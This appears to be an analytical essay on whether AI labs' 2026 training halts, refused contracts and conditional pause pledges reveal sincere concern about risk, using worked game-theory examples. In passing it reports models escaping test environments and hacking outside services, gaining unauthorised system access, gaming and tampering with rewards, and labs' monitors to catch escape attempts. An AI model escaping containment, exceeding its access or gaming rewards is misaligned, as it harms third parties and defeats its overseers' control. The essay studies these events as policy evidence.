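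The simplest self-interested explanation is that Anthropic started with a few trusted partners to protect itself, without any larger plan. If a customer had used Mythos to break into a hospital or a bank, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and an angry government. A company that cared only about its own survival could easily have made the same choice.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" to national security. Chatham House notes that no US company had received that label before. Anthropic and the Pentagon were still fighting over the label in court in July. A directive of 5 June also required government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Savine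 adds in the newsletter article *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* that Anthropic accepted a complete federal phase-out within six months, and that OpenAI took the Pentagon's contract within about three days.

This is the nearest thing in the record to a sacrifice by a lab while a rival was ready to benefit, though it was not a pause. It was displacement on a small scale. If Savine's account is right, Anthropic lost the business and the military still got its AI.

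The dispute became public only days after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic defended that change with the displacement argument, which would also have justified signing the Pentagon's contract and trying to be a moderating influence. Anthropic could reply that some work is wrong even if others would do it anyway, whereas pausing is meant to reduce a danger and makes sense only if it does. A critic can reasonably ask why it isn't also wrong to build a technology that might kill everyone, even if others would build it anyway.

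An insincere lab might still have refused, if it foresaw that refusing would do its business more good than harm. Agreeing would also have upset many of Anthropic's staff. But a company thinking only of profit had an obvious, quieter option in signing a deal, as Google later did. Anthropic instead held its position after the government began to punish it, and the punishment could have hurt its business much more than it seems to have.

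The refusal is weaker evidence of how much Anthropic cares about catastrophic risk. A lab could object strongly to surveillance and still be unwilling to give up its place in the race for the sake of a safer transition to powerful AI. Anthropic also did not refuse all work with the security services, since its engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

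### OpenAI's halts in July and August 2026

OpenAI's halts came closer to what a pause pledge would require, because they interrupted training. In July its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked several services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI at first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

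OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. It is the stage at which a model is most likely to be acting on computer systems while it learns. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

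A second concern overlapped with the first. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy. It slowed Astra's development and voluntarily told the White House. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

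The halts ended gradually. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, more than five weeks after disclosing the breach, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough. It planned to release the model soon, limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

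OpenAI seems to have used the time. It tightened the isolation of its research systems and started monitoring models' reasoning and actions during more of their training. In a simulated version of the test that had led to the breach, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, though, and OpenAI alone decided that the results justified going ahead, while it was also rewriting the framework that defined the threshold.

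The company says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't quantify them. It does say that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That is a substantial continuing expense, but one a company might willingly accept to avoid breaking into somebody else's computers again.

OpenAI had many other reasons to stop. It had just hacked outside companies and faced possible legal claims. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to get its models through a voluntary government review. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more researchers would have left without a pause. Altman said the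 breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

Toner welcomed the halt. She argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Which of those applies matters little to someone who只wants safer models, but it is crucial for judging a lab's sincerity. In July and August, OpenAI took that time mostly because it had to.

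### Anthropic's pauses

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its halt, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios called the contrast "a bit of a script flip". But Anthropic had already interrupted some training. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks with scoring rules) for several weeks.

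An incident triggered this pause too. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times, after somebody mistakenly left an outside tester's environment connected to the internet. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly its own cyber evaluations, while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that some high-risk environments were still on hold. Some needed human review and others a better detector.

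Anthropic had also slowed down before any of these incidents became public. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model had started gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Training continued, but the freeze gave staff time to check the tasks, and they flagged more than 10% for problems such as being broken or rewarding cheating. Around the same time, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped building most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

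The spring measures look better as evidence of sincerity because no scandal forced them, but a lab that cared only about profit would also have had reason to take them. One reason Anthropic gives is that Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers, and a company whose model is stolen loses its most valuable asset. Models trained on broken tasks are also worse products. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments became willing to attack simulated systems and tamper with its own rewards, and few customers would pay for that.

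Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, thinks that the pause in risky training environments was probably much more expensive than the pause in evaluations, but smaller than OpenAI's. He notes that neither company came close to what campaigners mean by a pause. He also points out that companies stop and restart individual processes all the time for engineering reasons, without announcing it. Announced pauses are therefore a slightly unreliable guide to how careful a lab is, since a lab that often halts work without saying so may be more careful than one that announces a single pause.

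### What would an insincere lab have done?

The acts differ a good deal in how easily self-interest explains them.

| Act | How long it lasted | What the lab gave up | How self-interest could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays Claude | Most of a year, to March 2023 | Probably the lead in consumer AI, by Amodei's account | An unproven product, and little expected loss |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Under three months until the public could use Fable 5 | Sales of its best model to the general public | Publicity, and fear of lawsuits or regulation |
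| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Still in court in July 2026 | Government business, and its standing with the administration | Approval from staff and customers |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training tasks and moves engineers | From about a month to a few months, spring 2026 | New product features and some research time | Better products, and protection against theft |
| OpenAI halts some training | Two weeks for most of it, until 28 August for the largest run | Research time, and computing power for monitoring | Legal claims, a share sale and departing staff |
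| Anthropic pauses risky training environments | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Research time | Legal claims, and confidence in its products |

A short halt after an accident reveals little about a lab's sincerity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a lab loses 0.5 for each week it halts training, and that two weeks of repairs would reduce its expected losses from lawsuits, regulation and resignations by 3. Even a lab that cared about nobody else would stop for those two weeks, because it would lose 1 to avoid an expected loss of 3.

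Now suppose that another four weeks would save the company only a further 0.5, but would lower the danger to everybody else by an amount that a sincere lab values at 3. The extra weeks cost 2. An insincere lab would go back to work, while a sincere one would stay stopped, because it would gain 3.5 in total. Outsiders therefore learn most from what a lab does after it has dealt with the threat to itself. (If the extra weeks earned an insincere lab goodwill worth more than 1.5, it would wait as well.)

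OpenAI's decision to hold its largest run until 28 August might be an example of those extra weeks, but it's hard to be confident because outsiders can't see when the company's own exposure ended. The largest run was also the one most likely to cause another embarrassing breach, so delaying it may also have protected the company.

Suppose that 90% of sincere labs and 75% of insincere ones would halt some training after their models had hacked another company. An outsider who thought a lab was 50% likely to be sincere should raise that estimate to only 55% if it halted training, but lower it to 29% if it didn't. The unconditional pledge is the opposite case, because refusing to make it reveals little.

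If 50% of sincere labs and 20% of insincere ones would have refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's refusal raises the estimated probability that it is sincere from 50% to 71%. If 40% of sincere labs and 20% of insincere ones would have made the 2022 delay, that raises it to 83%. Adding a halt after a breach raises it only to 86%. The percentages are only illustrative, and the acts are not really independent, because a wish to please the same idealistic staff could explain all of them. Anthropic may also have changed since 2022. But on any plausible figures, most of the evidence for its sincerity comes from the refusal and the delay, and very little from the halts of summer 2026.

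Companies often fail to do even what would benefit them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has given safety less priority than even its business interests over the next three to twelve months would justify. He adds that it is hard for a lab to slow down unilaterally even when doing so benefits it, though much easier than when it is a real sacrifice. If he is right, fewer than 75% of insincere labs, the share assumed here, would halt after a breach, and a halt would deserve more credit. Some of that credit would be for competence, because a well-run company that cared only about money would also halt.

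### Stopping some work alone

The halts show that a lab can stop some of its work for some weeks on its own and survive. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international way to slow development, and those at the biggest labs say that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. Yet OpenAI stopped an important part of its training for two weeks without any public promise that its rivals would do the same. Four days before OpenAI announced this, its closest competitor was saying that no such pause was necessary.

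It is harder to say how much ground OpenAI lost to competitors, because Anthropic was also holding back some training at about the same time, and so neither company faced a rival working at full speed.

The pauses also put little revenue at risk. Both labs kept selling their existing models, and each had another nearly ready. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 almost as soon as it had described its pause, and Mowshowitz assumes the model had finished training some time before. Customers will hardly notice if a lab stops training for a few weeks, because its next products already exist. An open-ended halt would become expensive once the lab had released those products and rivals had better ones to sell. Both labs had restarted most of their training long before that point.

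## What does a promise to stop only if rivals stop reveal?

Lab leaders who won't promise to stop alone have been more willing to say they might stop along with their rivals. A lab gives up almost nothing by making this conditional pledge while nobody expects its rivals to stop, so outsiders learn very little when a lab makes one and would learn more if it refused.

### What the leaders have said

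Trazzi had wanted a promise to halt, but Hassabis's answer at Davos, read strictly, commits him only to *advocating* a pause if the other big companies are willing.

Anthropic has gone further, but with more conditions. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of pausing. They expect that Anthropic would join a pause if the other developers at or near the frontier stopped, and if there were systems to verify that developers everywhere had stopped. Verification would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that cheated could take the lead.

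In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that appeared in late July, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not commit anybody to slowing down now. More than 1,200 employees have signed it. Amodei, Clark and Kaplan were among the first 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorses the request, which he describes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as one for mechanisms to use later.

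*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan for coordination that September. Anthropic would begin alone by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also said any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so a rival could accept the whole plan without promising to pause.

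The other leaders replied quickly. Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators in too. Musk also agreed, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, recalls that Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

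| Date (2026) | Speaker | Exact words | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis | "I think so" | Every other big AI company is willing |
| June | Anthropic | "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" | Verification works, and the others at or near the frontier do the same |
| July | Altman | "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" | None |
| September | Altman | "we need to pace the frontier" | None |
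| September | Musk | "Dario is right" | None |
| November | Amodei | "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" | Anthropic no longer believes that it can build AI safely |

Only Hassabis and Anthropic came close to a conditional pause pledge. Altman and Musk supported a slower pace without saying what their own companies would do if rivals stopped.

The November statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is harder to classify. It doesn't mention rivals, so it reads like an unconditional pledge, but its trigger is a belief held inside the company, which outsiders can't observe. In the same sentence, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, Anthropic had written that an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing. The two statements are compatible if Amodei objects to a full stop but not to a slower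 pace. Still, an outsider who took the June statement as a firm offer to pause now has reason to be less sure of it.

### Was Anthropic calling for a pause?

Many people took the June post as a call for a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* was more sceptical. It pointed to the qualifiers "if it were possible", "we think" and "likely", and suggested that a company about to go public had reason to hedge.

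Campaigners for an international ban on superintelligent AI objected that the post wasn't a call for a pause. In their view, Anthropic and OpenAI are deliberately vague, so that worried people hear caution while investors hear that work will continue. They pointed to Clark's CNN interview, in which he was asked about slowing the industry and said Anthropic would keep building.

Defenders of the post replied that the campaigners had cut Clark's answer short. He then compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said people might want the brake one day. The defenders accepted that Anthropic had made no firm commitment, but thought its uncertainty and the competition it faces could fully explain the hedging. They also argued that building the option to pause is valuable in itself. Someone who expects disaster should want the option because it is a step towards pausing, while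 those who expect AI to go well with sensible precautions might want it as one of those precautions, even if they think a pause today would be a terrible waste.

The defenders seem right about the policy. People can ask for an option together even if they would never agree on when to use it, which probably helps explain how the July letter got so many signatures from rival companies. But because nearly everyone can support such a request, supporting it is weak evidence of sincerity. Near the end of the June post, Anthropic makes a small promise to organise discussions about coordination with policymakers, researchers and other companies and to publish the results. That promise may be more informative, since outsiders can at least check whether Anthropic kept it.

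### Why the promise costs so little

In the signing game, an insincere lab would lose 12 by stopping alone. It would lose less in a joint pause, say 5, because no rival would take its customers or its place. Suppose there is a 20% chance that anybody builds good enough verification in time, and a 10% chance that the leading labs in all the relevant countries then agree to stop. The chance of a joint pause is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, so the insincere lab's expected loss from the promise is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Being believed is worth 6 to it, so it would make the promise even if this raised outsiders' estimate of its sincerity by only two percentage points, which would be worth 0.02 × 6 = 0.12.

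The 2% is invented, but there are good reasons to think the real chance is low. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but this falls far short of an agreement to stop.

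Musk's record shows how little such a promise can require. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling on every lab to pause the training of its most powerful models for six months, and a few months later he launched his own AI company. Because no lab had paused, he could answer a charge of hypocrisy by saying that nobody had met the condition. Felstead thinks the labs ignored the letter because none could be confident that the others would follow.

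Some critics think the leading companies would profit from a joint slowdown. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a rule and then asks the state to impose it on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies would struggle to afford the regulation he wants. The labs have also asked for an antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026) call this "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

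If these critics are right, an insincere lab in the lead might profit from keeping its promise. It could save 7 on training new models, lose 5 in sales, and stay in front. A lab that was behind would find a joint pause much less attractive, because it would lose the chance to catch up. So a conditional pledge from a trailing lab is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than one from the leader.

The cartel argument doesn't show that Anthropic is insincere, though. Amodei wants regulation to cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", and both a company trying to burden its competitors and a sincere lab that feared being displaced would want that.

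### Why a refusal would tell outsiders more

Suppose 95% of sincere labs and 80% of insincere ones would accept a conditional pledge. Out of 100 labs of each kind, 175 would accept, and 95 of those would be sincere, so an acceptance raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that a lab is sincere from 50% to only 54%. Of the 25 labs that would refuse, only 5 would be sincere, so a refusal lowers the estimate to 20%. With the unconditional pledge, by contrast, acceptance was rare and moved the estimate a long way.

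An insincere lab might refuse even a promise that commits it to almost nothing, for example because the promise could alarm investors or because managers worry that staff would one day hold them to it. But the estimate of 20% depends heavily on the assumption that very few sincere labs would refuse, and some of them may have honest objections. In November, Amodei gave two reasons for rejecting a pause, both of which a sincere lab could believe: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and AI will bring great benefits.

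| Sincere labs that refuse | Estimate after a refusal | Estimate after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 54% |
| 10% | 33% | 53% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |

In every row, 20% of insincere labs refuse. If sincere labs refuse just as often, outsiders learn nothing from whether a lab refuses. The reason a lab gives therefore matters a good deal. A lab that says a joint pause would be harmful has made an argument that others can examine, whereas one that won't discuss the question looks worse.

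Labs can also give a vague yes, as Altman did in his remarks about pacing. Suppose that 60 of the 100 sincere labs would give a clear yes, 35 a vague one, and 5 would refuse. For the insincere labs the figures are 20, 60 and 20. Counting clear and vague yeses together, the acceptance rates are the same as before, but now a clear yes raises the estimate to 75% and a vague one lowers it to 37%. Journalists who report every warm remark as support for a pause omit this information. An interviewer would learn more by asking a lab leader which companies would have to stop, and what would count as proof that they had.

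### Could enough cheap promises start a pause?

A promise that reveals little about a lab might still be useful. One critic of the hunger strikes told Trazzi that the other companies would almost certainly not stop unless the US government made them, so a statement from Hassabis would help only by making his position public. The critic would rather have asked Hassabis to call on the government to stop everyone. Another commenter agreed that DeepMind would give up little by making the statement and might even benefit, but thought this made it a clever demand, because DeepMind could easily accept it and the campaign would win publicity. Trazzi hoped that enough public statements would start coordination, even though no single statement could.

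Whether he is right depends on why the labs carry on. Suppose a sincere lab would lose 5 in a joint pause but values the lower risk at 9. It gains 4 if everybody stops, and carries on only because it doubts the others would. If all the labs are like this, public statements could remove the doubt. Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which is less hopeful, because each player would then rather carry on even if the others stopped. An insincere lab is in that position, but it would still like its rivals to stop, so it has a motive to say it would join them. Sincere labs know this, and will probably want a way to check anyone's statement before acting on it.

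The effect of a conditional pledge also depends on whether rivals must agree to stop or actually stop. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt if the other companies *agree* to. If every major lab signed his statement, all would have agreed, so all would have to halt. Anthropic expects to pause if the others actually *do* so. If every lab copied that wording, each could wait for the others to pause first, and none would have to stop to keep its word.

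One proposal is a private register, kept by a trusted third party, where chief executives could record that they were willing to discuss a joint pause. The third party would reveal an entry only if another chief executive had also made one, so nobody would have to speak first in public. Suppose each of five lab heads has an independent 40% chance of being willing. The chance that at least two are willing is about 66%, yet without the register all five might stay silent if speaking up alone would alarm investors or anger a government. The public would learn nothing from the register about who was sincere, because unmatched entries would stay secret. An insincere executive might also register just to find out which rivals were wavering. But starting a conversation requires much less trust than stopping work, and registering in bad faith would risk little more than a wasted meeting.

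### What would make the promise cost something?

A conditional pledge would be more informative if the lab might have to keep it. If sincere labs accept 95% of the time and insincere labs 80%, accepting rather than refusing raises outsiders' estimate of the chance that a lab is sincere by 34 percentage points. That increases an insincere lab's payoff by about 2, while a joint pause would reduce it by 5. An insincere lab will therefore accept unless it thinks the chance of a joint pause is above roughly 40%.

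A lab can raise that chance by being specific. If it names the companies that have to stop, it can't later point to another developer that hasn't. With a stated trigger, everyone knows when the promise applies, and a date settles who goes first. Agreed verification lets a lab act on its rivals' promises and makes it harder for the lab to break its own. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but the June post doesn't settle any of the three.

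Felstead describes a more detailed scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

Money spent now differs from a conditional promise because the lab loses it even if its rivals never stop. Whether the spending shows sincerity depends on what it buys. Suppose a lab spends 5 and outsiders take this as proof of sincerity. Being believed is worth 4 to a sincere lab and 6 to an insincere one, while a joint pause would gain the sincere lab 4 and lose the insincere lab 5. If the money goes on a conference that achieves nothing, only the insincere lab gains by paying. If it goes on verification that raises the chance of a joint pause by 30 percentage points, the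 sincere lab expects to get back 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so its net cost is 3.8 and it pays. The insincere lab expects to lose a further 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, for a total of 6.5, and refuses. Spending on verification separates the two labs because it makes a joint pause more likely, and only the sincere lab wants one.

By early December 2026 the labs had supplied only parts of this.

| What would add to the cost | The nearest thing on offer |
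|---|---|
| Named parties | Anthropic refers to developers "at or near the frontier", without naming any |
| A stated trigger | Amodei wants a law that blocks training when safety hasn't kept up with capabilities |
| A date | Anthropic set one for resuming its own delayed training, but not for a joint pause |
| Agreed verification | Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators in, which doesn't cover Chinese developers |
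| Money spent now | Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, according to The American Conservative |

The Accenture contract is large, but it pays for checks on Anthropic itself. The June post promises research into how labs could verify that others had stopped, but gives no budget for it.

Labs have a respectable excuse for staying vague. US antitrust law treats most agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever their purpose, and Felstead warns that a court might see a joint pause that way. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger public safety. A lab that lost such a case could owe triple damages. Felstead concludes that the commitment, verification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work would also help prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement.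 An insincere lab can use this excuse as easily as a sincere one. It is a weaker excuse for not funding research on verification, which a lab can do without any agreement with a competitor.

A law requiring every lab to stop would largely remove the antitrust problem, Felstead says, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei's November proposals point in this direction. One would legally require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones, while Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The difference is roughly how much longer he says Anthropic should wait if its American rivals have to wait too. Proposing a longer wait commits Anthropic to almost nothing while no such law is in prospect. Anthropic would have much more to lose if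 Congress took up a bill with a 90-day wait, and outsiders could then see whether its lobbyists supported it.

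## Could a limited pause or money at stake tell the two apart?

A lab that won't promise an open-ended pause might still make a smaller promise and stake money on it. On the right terms, only a sincere lab would accept. The terms matter more than the sum, because a modest deposit that the lab would lose by breaking its promise can show a good deal about its sincerity, even though spending a fortune unconditionally may show nothing.

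### Why spending alone may fail

In the signing game, being believed was worth 4 to a sincere lab and 6 to an insincere one. If outsiders trust any lab that spends a set sum on something with no other use, the sincere lab will pay up to 4 and the insincere lab up to 6. The insincere lab will therefore match any sum the sincere lab would pay.

Patell and Guest prove a similar result for states. In their model, a state is about to gain overwhelming power from AI, and a rival will start a war to prevent this unless the state can reassure it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restrained state and an aggressive state would each lose 5 in a war, and that the aggressive state would gain 8 by dominating its rival later. The restrained state will spend up to 5 to avoid the war and the aggressive one up to 13, so the aggressive state will match anything the restrained one spends. The money is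 gone whatever the state does next, so spending it doesn't change what the state will want to do with its power. Paying in instalments fails for the same reason.

The result carries over to companies if the insincere lab gains more from being believed, both labs feel the expense equally, and the money buys nothing that either wants. None of these conditions is certain. An insincere lab probably gains more from extra customers, since it cares more about profit. But a sincere lab may gain more from political goodwill, which it could use to win support for safety laws that an insincere lab wouldn't want. If being believed were worth 7 to the sincere lab and 6 to the insincere one, a payment between 6 and 7 would tell them apart, but outsiders would struggle to find such a narrow range. Labs also differ in how much cash they have, so a large payment may only show that a lab is rich.

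The most useful exception, as with spending on verification, is money that buys safety. If a sincere lab values each unit it spends on safety research at 0.4, an insincere lab values it at nothing, and outsiders ask each lab to spend 6.5 on it, the sincere lab's net cost is 6.5 × 0.6 = 3.9, so it pays. The insincere lab would lose 6.5 to gain 6, so it refuses. This works only if the sincere lab values the research at more than a third of its cost, because the sum must exceed 6 while the sincere lab's net cost stays below 4.

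That threshold is higher if the research also helps the insincere lab. Work on getting models to follow instructions, for example, makes them safer but also easier to sell. If the insincere lab recovers a fifth of its spending through better products, the sincere lab has to value the research at more than 47% of its cost. So outsiders learn most from spending on safety work that has little commercial use.

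Patell and Guest mention that spending can help indirectly, because voters may be angrier about a broken promise if their government also wasted money on it. A lab's staff might well react the same way. But spending would then work only by raising the penalty for breaking the promise, which a deposit does directly.

### How a deposit works

A deposit is a reducible cost, one that the sender pays first and can recover later. In Quek's example, a state builds bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight, and recovers some of the expense if war comes because the shelters reduce its losses. Patell and Guest instead use a deposit to signal restraint. Their state places resources in escrow with an independent third party and gets them back by keeping its promise of restraint.

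Suppose either lab would lose 8 in revenue and position by keeping a limited promise, such as a three-month halt. The sincere lab values the extra time for safety work at 5, so its net loss is 3. Each lab must put down a deposit of 7 when it signs, and outsiders take a signature as proof of sincerity.

| | Sincere lab | Insincere lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | 0 | 0 |
| **Signs and keeps the promise** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
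| **Signs and breaks the promise** | 4 − 7 = −3 | 6 − 7 = −1 |

The sincere lab signs, keeps its word and gets its money back. The insincere lab would lose at least 7 to gain 6, so it refuses.

This assumes that somebody always catches a breach. If the insincere lab has a 50% chance of getting away with it, a deposit of 7 costs it only 3.5 on average, and it gains 2.5 by signing and cheating. The deposit then has to exceed 12. In general, let D be the deposit and f the chance that a lab which breaks its promise loses it. The deposit separates the two labs when

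B_S > C_S, B_I < C_I and B_I < f × D.

The second condition is that the promise must be demanding enough that an insincere lab would rather go without the goodwill than keep its word. If the insincere lab lost only 5 by keeping the promise, it would sign, keep its word and gain 1, and a larger deposit would not change that. The same happens in Patell and Guest's basic model, where a large enough forfeit makes both kinds of state sign and behave, because even an aggressive state would rather keep the promise than fight a war. A deposit can tell the two apart only when they assume that an aggressive state would prefer an early war to leaving its power unused.

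A deposit that is slightly too small can still be informative. Sawada and colleagues find that a state with low resolve sometimes bluffs when the penalty for backing down is too small. With a deposit of 5 and certain detection, the insincere lab would sign a fifth of the time, and a signature would raise outsiders' estimate that the lab is sincere from 50% to 83%. With a deposit below 4.5, a signature would be worth so little that the sincere lab would refuse to sign. But outsiders may judge signatures less carefully than this. In Quek's experiments, even a small reducible cost made a signal more believable, so a lab might win trust with a deposit of 2, which would deter nobody.

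A sincere lab also has to worry that the judge will take its deposit by mistake. It gains only 1 by signing, so with a deposit of 7 it will refuse if it sees more than about a 14% chance of losing the money unfairly. If outsiders set the deposit at just over 12 because they miss half of all breaches, it will accept only about an 8% chance. On these numbers, the judge has to be more than six times as likely to take the money from a lab that broke its promise as from one that kept it, and raising the deposit can't make up for a judge who is less accurate than that.

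### Problems with escrow

Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow for states, and each looks somewhat easier for companies.

One problem is when to return the money, since a state could behave until it got its deposit back and then attack. They suggest a deposit that never has to end, such as a large number of AI chips in a country over which the state has little control. The state could keep using the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. This might suit a lab well, since labs already run many of their models on other companies' hardware. It would also avoid locking up cash. If tying up money cost a lab 10% of the sum, a deposit of 13 would raise the sincere lab's cost from 3 to 4.3, and the lab would refuse.

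The second difficulty is deciding how large a deposit to ask for, because the power shift problem applies to deposits too. Patell and Guest suggest deposits that grow over time or, more speculatively, deposits of things that AI wouldn't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A promise that lasts a few months largely avoids the problem, because the lab won't change much in that time.

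The third is theft, since a powerful state might take its deposit back by force. A lab would be more likely to sue or lobby, so it would have to agree when it signed that the judge's decision is final.

Labs could back several kinds of promise with deposits. None seems to have done so yet, although some have made the promises without deposits.

| Promise | Who could hold the money | Who could judge a breach | What labs have done |
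|---|---|---|---|
| A halt of about three months | A bank | An auditor who can see the lab's computing records | Shorter and partial halts, with no deposit |
| A delay while the lab leads | A bank, or the owner of the lab's chips | A panel that compares its models with its rivals' | Anthropic has promised one, and judges its own lead |
| Founders and staff give up shares | A trustee | An arbitrator | Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged shares to charity, whatever the company does |
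| A forfeitable bond on some other safety promise | A bank or a bond insurer | An arbitrator named in the bond | Apparently nothing |
| A fixed share of computing power for safety | The company that owns the data centre | An auditor, using an agreed definition of safety work | OpenAI promised 20% in 2023, with no deposit |

### A halt of fixed length

A short halt causes less displacement, but it is also easier for an insincere lab to accept. If the losses above build up evenly over three months, the sincere lab loses 1 per month and the insincere lab about 2.7. An insincere lab would accept any halt shorter than two and a quarter months, since it would lose less than the 6 it gains. A sincere lab would accept a halt of up to four months. A three-month halt therefore tells them apart, because only the sincere lab would accept it. Both labs would accept a two-week halt, even with a huge deposit,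 so it would not tell them apart.

The real window is probably narrower. Displacement may get worse as a halt goes on, so a sincere lab would lose more in the later months. An insincere lab can also reduce its losses by preparing data, designing its next model and buying chips during the halt, then training faster afterwards. If it could recover half its losses this way, it would lose 4 instead of 8, and it would sign.

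Timing matters for the same reason. A lab with a new model ready to sell loses little by stopping, so outsiders could choose the starting date, perhaps at random within a year.

The terms would also have to specify what the lab must stop. An auditor could check fairly easily whether the lab's main clusters were running a large training job, but not whether it had rented chips elsewhere under another name. A rule against large training runs would therefore be easier to enforce than the one proposed to Anthropic in June 2026, a three-month halt to all work on more capable models. If the broader rule cut the chance of detection from 90% to 50%, the deposit would have to rise from about 6.7 to more than 12.

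### A delay that lasts while the lab leads

Anthropic's promise to delay if it leads the field has a different kind of limit. Under the appendix to version 3.0 of its policy, the promise applies if the company has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay ends when Anthropic can make its safety argument, or when it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

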